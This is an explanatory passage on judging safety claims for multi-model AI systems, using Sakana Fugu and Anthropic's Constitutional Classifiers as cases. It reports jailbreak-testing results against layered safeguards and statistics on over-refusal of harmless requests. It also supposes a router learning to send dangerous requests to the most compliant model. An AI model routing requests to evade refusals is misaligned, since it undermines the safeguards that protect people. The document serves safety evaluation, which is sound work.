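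Gao proposes a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are real failures. This works for a single product, but a comparison needs a separate precision for each product, because precision falls as failures become rarer. In the example with rates of 1.0% and 0.2%, precision is 31% for Model B (90 of 288) and 8% for System S (18 of 218). Multiplying both rates by the same precision would leave the apparent reduction at 24%.

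The most practical remedy is for people to read every trial that the judge flags, which in the example means 506 trials out of 20,000. After they remove the false alarms, 90 failures remain for Model B and 18 for System S, which is again a reduction of 80%. The judge missed another 10 failures for Model B and 2 for System S, but these don't affect the percentage as long as the judge misses the same share for both products. Checking that assumption takes far more work, because only about one in a thousand of Model B's unflagged trials is a failure, and even fewer of System S's are.

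## Which baseline, and in what configuration

When Sakana AI opened a trial of its multi-model system Sakana Fugu in April 2026, it listed Google's Gemini 3.1 at 90.3 on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), from June, lists the same model at 88.5 on the same test. The scores for Claude and GPT fell further, although Sakana had switched to newer versions of both. Claude fell from 92.4 (Opus 4.6) to 87.8 (Opus 4.8), and GPT fell from 92.1 (GPT-5.4) to 85.3 (GPT-5.5).

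The rivals' lower scores in June are more likely to come from a change in the test setup than from a decline in the models. For the June table, Sakana took its rivals' LiveCodeBench scores from Vals AI, a company that runs its own version of the test. Fugu-Ultra, the stronger of Sakana's two products, scored 93.2 in June. That is 4.7 points ahead of the best rival in the June table, but only 0.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6's April score.

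### What an evaluator has to fix

A model's name does not identify a baseline, because the same model can behave differently from one setup to the next. For Model B in the standing example, a complete description would cover:

- The exact version and the dates of the tests. Sakana sells Fugu-Ultra under the identifier fugu-ultra-20260615, which is more precise than "Fugu-Ultra".
- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. An instruction to ask before deleting anything could prevent many failures without a second model.
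- The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. In Cisco's tests, one such setting was enough to change a model's bypass rate.
- The tools the model can use and the software that connects it to them, often called a harness.
- The permissions it has. An agent that cannot delete files will never fail by deleting them.
- The safeguards that are active, including the provider's own filters.

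Reasoning settings are hard to match across companies. In its launch examples, Sakana AI compared Fugu with Gemini 3.1 Pro on "high", Opus 4.8 on "max" and GPT-5.5 on "xhigh". Each company chooses its own labels, so "high" for one model may use more compute than "max" for another.

The test harness can unintentionally favour one side. On the scientific programming test SciCode, Sakana AI found that outdated software packages made correct solutions fail, so it updated them before testing Fugu. But it took its rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. If the leaderboard runs still used the old packages, the rivals lost points for answers that would have been marked correct in Fugu's test.

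Using identical settings isn't always fair. Suppose the developer of System S spends three weeks improving its system prompt, then gives the same prompt to Model B. The prompt may suit the main model in System S and confuse Model B. An evaluator can instead let each side use the configuration its own developer recommends, or spend equal effort improving each side's configuration. Either choice is defensible as long as the seller states which was used.

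### Safeguards on one side of the comparison

Many people use a model through a consumer product, such as a chat app, while software companies usually use it through a developer interface, which lets their programs send it requests. The consumer product may add a system prompt, filters and monitoring that the developer interface leaves out. "We tested Model B" could therefore mean the model with all of its provider's protections or with only the refusals it learned in training.

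A seller who compares a full multi-model system with a model without safeguards is mostly measuring the effect of the safeguards. An evaluator could, for example, run both products on the same 500 tasks, once with their safeguards off and once with them on. System S's safeguards are its checking model and a filter on incoming requests.

| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of Model B | 25 | 10 |
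| Failures of System S | 20 | 5 |
| Reduction achieved by System S | 20% | 50% |

The advertised 80% reduction comes from comparing Model B without safeguards (25 failures) to System S with safeguards (5 failures). Each column compares the two with safeguards either on for both or off for both, and neither column shows an 80% reduction.

The bare model can still be the right baseline for some buyers. If a company would otherwise connect Model B to its software with nothing added, switching to System S would prevent 80% of the failures. But turning on the safeguards that Model B's provider offers would prevent 60%. A seller who claims that combining models makes a system safer should compare that system with Model B plus those safeguards.

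*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. It was written for FAR.AI, which also runs the leaderboard of attack costs. Results without safeguards show what an attacker could gain if the safeguards failed or if someone stole the model and removed them, while results with safeguards show whether they work. If a company publishes only the results with safeguards, its model may look safe because it knows too little to be dangerous, and the same safeguards might not be enough for a more capable successor.

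To illustrate the argument, Bowen and colleagues tested four models that are now only of historical interest. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions too mild to trigger the filters. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| | Correct answers to the mild questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
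|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same level of knowledge, but GPT-4o complied far more often. Of the three models that rarely complied, o1 would have been the most useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards, and compliance rates alone would not show this.

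The same reasoning applies to System S. Its 20 failures with safeguards off show how much its safety depends on the checking model and the filter. A seller could also lower the risk rate by choosing a main model too weak to do much harm, but that model would probably also be worse at the buyer's legitimate work.

### How Sakana Fugu works

Fugu is a useful case because Sakana AI names its rivals and explains its method in unusual detail. Both versions have a language model as coordinator and a pool of other companies' models that do the work.

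The faster version, called simply Fugu, is a router. Its coordinator reads the request, gives each model in the pool a score and passes the request to one of them. In a long task it can choose again at every turn. To train it, Sakana first ran every model in the pool several times on questions with known answers. It then converted the models' average results into target shares:

target share of model *j* = exp(*r*ⱼ ÷ *τ*) ÷ sum of exp(*r* ÷ *τ*) over all models

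Here *r* is a model's average result on the question, and *τ* controls how strongly the best model dominates. If three models average 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and *τ* is 0.3, their target shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The coordinator learns to predict these shares from the question alone. In a second stage, Sakana repeatedly made random changes to the coordinator, tried the results on complete programming tasks and combined the variants that finished the most tasks.

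Fugu-Ultra is an orchestrator. It writes a plan of up to five steps, and each step names a piece of work, a model to do it and the earlier results that model may read. During training, a plan that the software could not read scored 0, a readable plan with a wrong final answer scored 0.5, and one with a correct answer scored 1. In one test, Fugu-Ultra had to set up a server for software packages. It assigned GPT-5.5 to build the server and then Opus 4.8 to look for risks. Opus found that GPT's check that the server was reachable had given a false result, and GPT used the findings to finish the job.

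### The rivals in Fugu's own pool

The three named rivals in Sakana AI's main table, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, are all members of Fugu's pool. Sakana AI chose them because it wanted to know whether the combination could do better than its parts. The table below shows five of the 11 tests and an average for all of them.

| | Best of the three rivals | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
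| SWE Bench Pro (repairing software) | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) | 86.6 | 93.6 |
| Mean of all 11 tests | 72.8 | 71.9 | 74.4 |

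Five days after the launch, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 published a critical article, *Fable平替登顶真相* (2026). Its headline argument is that Fugu hired Opus rather than beat it. Fugu calls on Opus, Gemini and GPT to answer the questions, and the combined score is reported as Fugu's. The outlet calls this a rented victory and asks which points belong to the models Fugu calls and which to Fugu itself.

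Sakana AI is open about Fugu's use of other models, which it considers the point of the product. It argues that each model has strengths the others lack, so a system that chooses well among them can outperform them all. Developers can then improve results without training a larger model. Customers also depend less on a single supplier, because Fugu can switch to another model if one becomes unavailable. This was a concern in June, when US export controls had just cut off access to Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos.

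The scores support part of Sakana's case. Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7 on SWE Bench Pro, higher than any rival in its pool. As 新智元 concedes, this refutes some critics' argument that a system can't outperform the strongest model in its pool. Across the 11 tests, Fugu-Ultra beat the best of the three rivals on seven, tied on one and lost on three. Fable 5, which was outside the pool, scored 80.0 on SWE Bench Pro.

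However, much of the advantage may come from using the right model for each kind of task. Fugu-Ultra averages 3.9 points more than GPT-5.5, which has the highest average of the three rivals at 70.5. Using the best of the three rivals for each test would raise that average to 72.8, and this gain of 2.3 points is about 60% of Fugu-Ultra's lead. The calculation is rough because it averages unlike tests and picks the best model in hindsight. The simpler Fugu averages less than 72.8, and on SWE Bench Pro it scored 10.2 points less than Opus 4.8, a model it could have used for every task.

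Sakana also took most of its rivals' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards instead of running the models itself. On SWE Bench Pro, for instance, all three rivals' scores came from their developers. Different test conditions may therefore explain some of the 10.2-point deficit and some of Fugu-Ultra's 4.5-point lead.

### What the same design would mean for a safety claim

All of these scores measure capability, and Sakana AI did not claim that Fugu was safer than its rivals. The closest the launch material comes to a safety claim is a testimonial from a security engineer, who reports that Fugu stayed within the limits of an assignment and avoided destructive actions. The testimonial describes one user's experience and includes no baseline or number of trials.

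Suppose System S uses the same design, Model B is in its pool, and the seller advertises an 80% lower risk rate. If System S passes a harmful request to Model B and Model B refuses, Model B deserves the credit. Any safety advantage over Model B must come from what System S does differently, such as sending some requests to other models or having a second model check the result. To learn which of these helps, an evaluator needs to know which model handled each trial. Sakana AI does not disclose this for Fugu and describes the information as proprietary.

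Sakana rewarded its coordinators for correct answers and finished tasks. Refusals received no reward, so a coordinator trained this way could learn to avoid the more cautious models in its pool. This would be an improvement when those models refuse harmless requests, but it could also lead the coordinator to send a dangerous request to whichever model is most likely to comply. Nobody has shown that Fugu does this. Capability scores could not reveal it, so a seller who makes a safety claim for such a system would have to test for it.

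Borrowed baseline scores would also distort a safety comparison more than a programming one. A computer can check the answers to a programming test, so scores from two laboratories are at least roughly comparable. Developers' published risk rates use different definitions of failure and different judges, which can change a rate severalfold. The seller of System S would therefore have to run Model B, or pay someone else to run it, on the same tasks and with the same judge.

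### Comparisons that isolate the benefit of combining models

Even when both products have their safeguards on and run under the same conditions, System S may be safer for reasons that have little to do with combining different models. It usually makes more model calls per task, it may include a model that is safer than Model B, and it reviews its own work before acting. An evaluator can test these explanations by giving single models the same advantages. In the invented results below, each system runs the same 500 tasks, and System S fails 5 times.

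| System compared with System S | Failures | Reduction achieved by System S | Explanation that a clear lead would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B alone, one call per task | 25 | 80% | Model B was already as safe |
| Model B with equal calls and compute | 15 | 67% | Extra computing is enough |
| Model B checked by a copy of itself | 8 | 38% | Any second look would do |
| Best single model in the pool | 12 | 58% | One model is safer than Model B, and the rest add nothing |

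For the comparison with equal resources, Model B gets as many calls per task as System S and about as much compute. If System S makes three calls, Model B could draft an answer, criticise it and write a final version. The judge should grade only the final version. If Model B instead made three separate attempts and the judge counted a failure whenever any of them was harmful, the extra calls would give it more chances to fail without letting it correct itself.

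The number of calls is only a rough guide to computation, because a call to a large model can use many times more than a call to a small one. Evaluators should report the number of calls, the amount of text processed and the time taken. Price is a poor substitute for these measures because it may not reflect how many models were used. Sakana AI, for example, charges for Fugu at the rate of the most expensive model involved, however many take part.

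Sakana AI came close to a matched comparison in its test of automated research, in which AI agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. It gave Fugu-Ultra and three rivals 123 experiments each, with the same computing budget per experiment, and repeated the procedure three times. The budget covered the experiments but not the calls to the models that planned them, so Fugu-Ultra may have used more computing overall. On a measure where lower is better, Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 and the best rival 0.9781. Repeated runs typically varied by 0.001 to 0.002, more than the gap between the two.

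A multi-model system can use fewer resources than its baseline. 新智元 describes a test by a user, Mark Santos, who had Fugu-Ultra and Opus 4.8 build the same small game. Fugu-Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85. Santos preferred Opus's game. Each system made only one attempt, but the test shows that matching resources can mean giving more to the multi-model system.

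The comparison with a copy of the same model is particularly important for products with a checking model. The copy gets the checking model's instructions and the same power to block an action. In the table, having Model B check itself prevents 17 of the 20 failures that System S prevents. Using a different checking model therefore accounts for at most three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A copy may overlook the same mistakes that the original makes, which is some reason to expect a different model to do better, but the seller has to show that it does.

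Fugu-Ultra sometimes runs more than one instance of the same model. In an example Sakana AI describes, Fugu-Ultra had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately answer a question about a computer game, then had a second instance of Gemini combine their partly correct answers into a correct one. The success may have come from using two different models, or from having a model review the first answers. If it came from the review, two answers from Gemini and a third call to combine them might have worked just as well.

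Sellers have the most reason to avoid the best single model in the pool as a baseline, because a buyer could use that model alone if it fails as rarely as System S. The evaluator should choose the best model on one set of tasks and compare it with System S on another. Otherwise, a model that got lucky on the test will look like the best one. Finding the best model for each category of task is also useful, since a buyer can often send different kinds of work to different models without an elaborate system.

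### Removing one part at a time

An ablation is a rerun of the evaluation with one component removed, to show what that component contributes. If System S fails 5 times in 500 trials with its checking model and 7 times without it, the checking model appears to prevent only 2 failures.

That conclusion can be wrong when two components do the same job. The 20 failures with safeguards off show what happens when an evaluator removes both the checking model and the filter:

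| Checking model | Filter | Failures in 500 trials |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 5 |
| On | Off | 6 |
| Off | On | 7 |
| Off | Off | 20 |

Removing either component alone makes little difference because the other catches most of the same failures. Someone who saw only the first three rows might conclude that neither component is worth including. An evaluator should therefore also remove components together, at least when they guard against the same failures.

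The technical report on Fugu contains no ablations, and no single model in it receives as many calls as Fugu-Ultra. Outsiders could run some ablations on the simpler Fugu, because Sakana AI lets customers exclude particular models from its pool. A tester could exclude Opus 4.8, for example, and see how much the results change. Fugu-Ultra's pool is fixed, so only Sakana could run these tests on the stronger product. *Fugu blends models task by task*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the orchestration recipes and training data among the details Sakana has not disclosed.

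The option to exclude models would complicate a safety claim. If the seller of System S tested it with the full pool of models and a hospital then excluded two of them for privacy reasons, the published risk rate would have been measured on a different system from the one the hospital uses.

An ablation would also help to explain Fugu's first major update. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that the new version scores up to 7.9 points higher than the original and beats Fable 5 on complex programming and reasoning tasks, without Fable in its pool. The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable* points out that all of the figures come from Sakana. The company calls the release an orchestration upgrade, but it also added newer models to the pool, which could have produced most of the gain even if the coordination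 had stayed the same. Sakana could separate the two effects by running the old coordinator with each model replaced by the same company's newer version.

### How quickly a comparison goes out of date

Between April and June, Sakana replaced two of the three rival models in its comparisons with newer versions. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

Fugu also changes. When a new frontier model comes out, Sakana AI expects to spend about two weeks training and testing an updated Fugu before releasing it. Sakana AI warns on its developer page that the published results date from June 2026 and that it continuously updates the pool and retrains the coordinators. A buyer who reads the June results later in the year may therefore be getting a different pool, a different coordinator or both.

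Some changes are harder to notice because the name stays the same. A provider can point a general name, such as "Model B latest", to a new version, or change the filters around a model. A dated identifier helps only if the provider freezes everything behind it. For a multi-model system, that includes every model in the pool, some of which may belong to companies the seller does not control.

Suppose Model B fails 25 times in 500 trials in March, and System S fails 5 times in 500 trials in May. In April, Model B's provider improved its training, and a new run of 500 trials would give only 10 failures. The seller's claim of an 80% reduction in failures was wrong when published, because the reduction against the current Model B was 50%. If System S uses Model B as one of its own models, the April update may also have made System S more or less safe.

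Running both systems in the same period, with their trials mixed together, prevents this mistake. The evaluator can also run a fixed set of tasks at the start and end of the test to detect changes, although a small set will reveal only large ones. After publication, the seller should repeat the comparison whenever either product changes, and give the test dates and both version identifiers wherever the 80% figure appears.

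## How combining models changes failures and refusals

The usual case for a multi-model system is that if one model makes a mistake, another will catch it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The models make different mistakes.
2. For each failure, at least one model recognises it.
3. The system acts on that model's verdict.

If all three conditions hold, the combination should fail less often than any of its members. But models that usually make different mistakes can still all fail on the most dangerous requests. Two models that miss a danger can also outvote one that detects it.

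### Two checks that each miss 5%

Suppose two checks examine every dangerous action, either one can block it, and each misses 5% of them. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more likely, both miss 5% × 5% = 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same actions, the second check adds nothing and 5% still get through. Cases in between depend on the correlation *ρ*, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. If each check has a miss rate of *p*, then

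share that both miss = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

At a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 1.7%.

| Correlation | Both checks miss | Misses in 10,000 dangerous actions | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 73 | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 168 | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 263 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 500 | 100% |

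Even with a correlation of only 0.3, the two checks let through nearly seven times as many dangerous actions as they would if they were independent. The last column shows why: the second check matters only for actions that the first one missed, and those tend to be the hard cases.

In the standing example, suppose the main model in System S is as fallible as Model B and produces 25 failures in 500 trials. To bring the total down to 5, the checking model has to catch 20 of those 25. Even if it catches 95% of dangerous actions in general, as a seller might point out, it will miss about a third of the 25 if its misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the main model's failures. That leaves about 8 failures, a reduction of 67% instead of 80%.

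### How often different models make the same errors

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. They hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make unrelated mistakes, so that the versions could check one another. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), Knight and Leveson tested this assumption and found that it did not hold.

Recent measurements of language models also show a lot of overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave several models 500 practical calculations and found correlations between their results of roughly 0.38 to 0.65. The highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which come from different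 companies in different countries. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a test question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

The formula for two checks requires the correlation between missed dangers. These numbers describe forecasts, sums and exam questions, so they can't be used in it directly, but they do make independence a poor default assumption. A seller who multiplies two miss rates together should have to show that the misses are independent.

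Choosing models from different companies may help less than a buyer would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap substantially more between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and also between models that are more accurate. The best models from rival companies may therefore make many of the same errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found only a small advantage from combining models from different companies. On a mix of general tests, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

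There is less evidence about safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared pairs of defences against jailbreaks. The two most alike, which both read the internal states of the same model, had a correlation of 0.646. That was only 0.026 above the study's estimate of the correlation without a shared mechanism. One explanation is that some harmful requests are hard for every safeguard to recognise. If so, replacing one safeguard with a different kind would remove only part of the overlap.

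The same study distinguishes two tests that are easy to confuse. In the first, testers attack each safeguard separately and check whether the safeguards are weak against the same kinds of harm. In the second, they take the exact prompts that got past one safeguard and run them through the others. Only the second test shows how often the whole system fails, because every safeguard in a working product sees the same prompt.

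Deliberate attacks can also undo the benefit of layering. In the FAR.AI paper *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that layered safeguards were far weaker against attacks designed for them than against standard ones.

### Three or more models

With three checks, knowing each check's miss rate and every pairwise correlation isn't enough to determine how often all three fail together. Suppose each check misses 50 of 1,000 dangerous actions and each pair has 17 misses in common, a correlation of about 0.3. If the 17 are the same for every pair, all three checks miss them and 17 dangerous actions get through. If each pair shares a different 17, with no overlap, the third check always catches what the other two miss, and nothing gets through.

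Chen shows that this holds for any group of three or more models. Chen also measured how often a large group fails together, by giving the same 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Its predictions were accurate for pairs, but the gap widened as Chen added models. With only 17 such problems, the confidence interval is wide (3.0% to 8.1%), but even its lower end is above the prediction.

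A multiple-choice test can make a panel of models look more reliable than it would be on open-ended work, because with enough models, one will usually guess the right option. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right every time. When Chen removed the options and asked the questions again, all the models failed on the same 10.

Chen uses these joint failures to calculate a ceiling on accuracy. A router or a vote can only return an answer that one of its models gave, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. Safety checks have an equivalent floor on the share of dangerous actions they miss, because no rule for combining their verdicts will block an action that every check misses. A seller can measure this floor by running each check on the same dangerous cases and counting how many get past all of them.

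### Whether the system acts on the catch

A multi-model system can also discard correct answers that some of its models give. On the test of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among the 15 was right on only 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

Chen found the same pattern when he tried all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 10 percentage points below the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one. Four routers did hardly any better than the best single model. One of them, a language model given a summary of every candidate's strengths, picked that model every time.

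When the models were about equally good, a mixed group of three beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. This small gain disappears if weak models can outvote a strong one.

For safety checks, the rule for combining verdicts has an even larger effect. Suppose two independent checks each miss 5% of dangerous actions and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
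|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 5% | 1% |
| Two checks, either can block | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Two checks, both must agree to block | 9.75% | 0.01% |

With the first rule for combining two checks, the system misses a twentieth as many dangerous actions as one check alone, while with the second it misses nearly twice as many. "Two models review every action" could describe either rule, so a buyer needs to ask which one the product follows.

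### What extra checks cost

Each check that can block an action on its own also adds false refusals. If five checks each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they block

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

Hippocratic AI's newest system has 30 supervisor models. With 30 such checks, the figure would be 26%. A supervisor that corrects a reply instead of blocking it partly avoids this problem.

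Correlation benefits the buyer here, because if all five checks wrongly block the same requests, the total stays at 1%. A seller therefore wants checks that miss different dangers but wrongly block the same harmless requests. Real checks are not guaranteed to behave this way.

A low bypass rate means little without the false-refusal rate. For example, *BioFirewall* (2026) gave several Claude models a mixture of toxin and harmless biological sequences to screen and recorded how often each model declined to engage.

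| | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

A biologist would probably prefer Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5 refuses nearly six times as many harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 is the most cautious model, and arguably the safest, judged only by the first column, but its lead over Opus 4.8 on toxins is 6.4 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance.

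### The trade-off curve

Many checking models give each request or reply a suspicion score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the system blocks it. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. An evaluator can show this trade-off as a curve by plotting the bypass rate against the false-refusal rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves a product along its curve. A better product has a lower curve, with fewer bypasses at the same false-refusal rate.

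In the following invented results, Model B runs with its provider's filter and System S with its checking model.

| Harmless requests blocked | Bypass rate of Model B | Bypass rate of System S | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 4% | 20% |
| 5% | 2% | 1% | 50% |

A seller who sets System S to block 5% of harmless requests and Model B to block 1% will get bypass rates of 1% and 5% respectively, an 80% reduction. At equal false-refusal rates, the reduction is never more than 50%. Most of the advertised gain comes from the stricter threshold, which Model B's owner could also adopt. The two systems' curves of bypass rate against false-refusal rate can also cross, in which case the better product depends on how many false refusals the buyer will tolerate.

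Fixing the false-refusal rate before measuring bypasses avoids the problem. In *STACK*, the peer-reviewed version of FAR.AI's study, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) adjusted every set of safeguards until it refused 15% of the same set of harmless requests. That rate is too high for most real products, but it gave all the safeguards the same advantage against attacks.

The multi-model system and the baseline also have to be tested on the same harmless requests, which should resemble what the buyer's users ask. A chemical weapons filter will seldom block requests for help with emails, but it may often block chemistry students' questions. A seller could report a very low false-refusal rate by testing only on email requests.

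### One score for both rates

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis released on 1 December 2026 handles the trade-off with a weighted mean of the two rates. It tests each model on harmful and harmless requests of the same harm type, so a model can't make up for refusing chemistry questions by answering easy ones about cooking.

A weighted mean of refusal and answer rates can hide very different behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score (2 × 99 + 60) ÷ 3 = 86. A model that refuses 84% and answers 90% would get the same score, but it would let through 16 times as many harmful requests and block a quarter as many harmless ones. The score is useful for ranking, but a buyer should look at both rates.

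Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's API, where a filter may stop a request before it reaches the model.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own interfaces and runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. Its reason is that a motivated attacker would face the same conditions. The comparison is therefore realistic, but a closed model may rank above an open one because of a safety classifier in its maker's interface, even if it hasn't learned to refuse any better.

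*RefusalBench* shows that the interface can greatly affect refusal rates. In May 2026, 19 leading models received identical prompts about biological research, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Access through Anthropic's interface made the odds of a refusal about 21 times as high. Because 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code, the study attributes this effect to the access route rather than to the models themselves. If System S calls a model through such an interface, some of its refusals may come from a filter that the seller neither built nor controls.

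### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed comparison of a main model with and without other models checking it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the reply as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both classifiers on examples that an AI model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which the company calls a constitution.

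In the automated tests, which covered chemical weapons, adding the classifiers reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's bypass rate from 86% to 4.4%, a relative reduction of 95%, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

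Because the main model is the same in both systems, the difference must come from the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the checker, with written instructions instead of special training, which is close to the comparison with a copy of the same model. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks than any version of this prompted checker, with fewer added refusals and less computing, so adding a second check can't explain the whole gain.

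The paper's best-known result concerns a different system, a prototype that Anthropic invited people to attack before the automated tests. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website.

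| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than the unguarded model |
| Test | People, about 4,720 hours | Automated attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Bypass rate of 4.4%, down from 86% |

The thousands of hours and the 0.38 points come from two different systems, so quoting them together combines the strengths of both. The paper's comparison doesn't show how the improved version would have held up against the people who attacked the earlier one. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

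Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer's contribution on a random sample of the human testers' prompts. The bypass rate was 16% for a model without safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The starting rate is low, probably because the testers had written the prompts to get past the classifiers. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed, but there is no result for the output classifier alone, so a reader can't tell whether the two make independent errors. A rate of 75% by itself would suggest that they do, while a rate of 98% would mean that the output classifier does much worse on the attacks that the input classifier misses.

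### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four designs. The first has separate input and output classifiers, like the 2025 system. The second replaces them with one classifier that processes the request and the reply together. The third is a cascade, in which a small classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger one. The fourth replaces the small classifier with a probe, a calculation on the numbers inside the main model as it writes, which takes very little compute. When the probe flags a conversation, an external classifier also checks it, and the system combines their scores.

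Human testers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced more than five answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Added computing, first design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
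| One classifier for both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design has 73% fewer vulnerabilities per attempt than the first, but this figure is based on only one discovered vulnerability. A second would have doubled the final design's rate to 1.0, slightly above the rates of the two designs before it. The four designs also protected three different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the rewards before testing the cascade. They cite the 2025 paper for the view that the classifiers matter much more than the model they protect.

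The computing savings are much clearer. The probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and Anthropic estimates the total added computation at about 1%, down from 23.7%.

The size of the drop in false refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop 32%. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

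Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. The one vulnerability they discovered took 30 hours to find, and they found no universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak that worked fully against the cascade, but outside experts later found one with considerable effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends heavily on who does the testing.

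The most relevant evidence for the argument about different mistakes comes from a separate test on about 7,000 stored conversations from earlier attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set every combination of checks to the same false-refusal rate of 0.1%. Combining the probe with one external classifier stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers, and it used less compute. The scores of the probe and the classifier were also less correlated. Both had learned from much the same examples, so the benefit probably came from their different inputs, since the classifier reads the text and the probe reads the main model's internal activations. The researchers chose the best weighting on the test data itself, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

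### Failures that only a combination has

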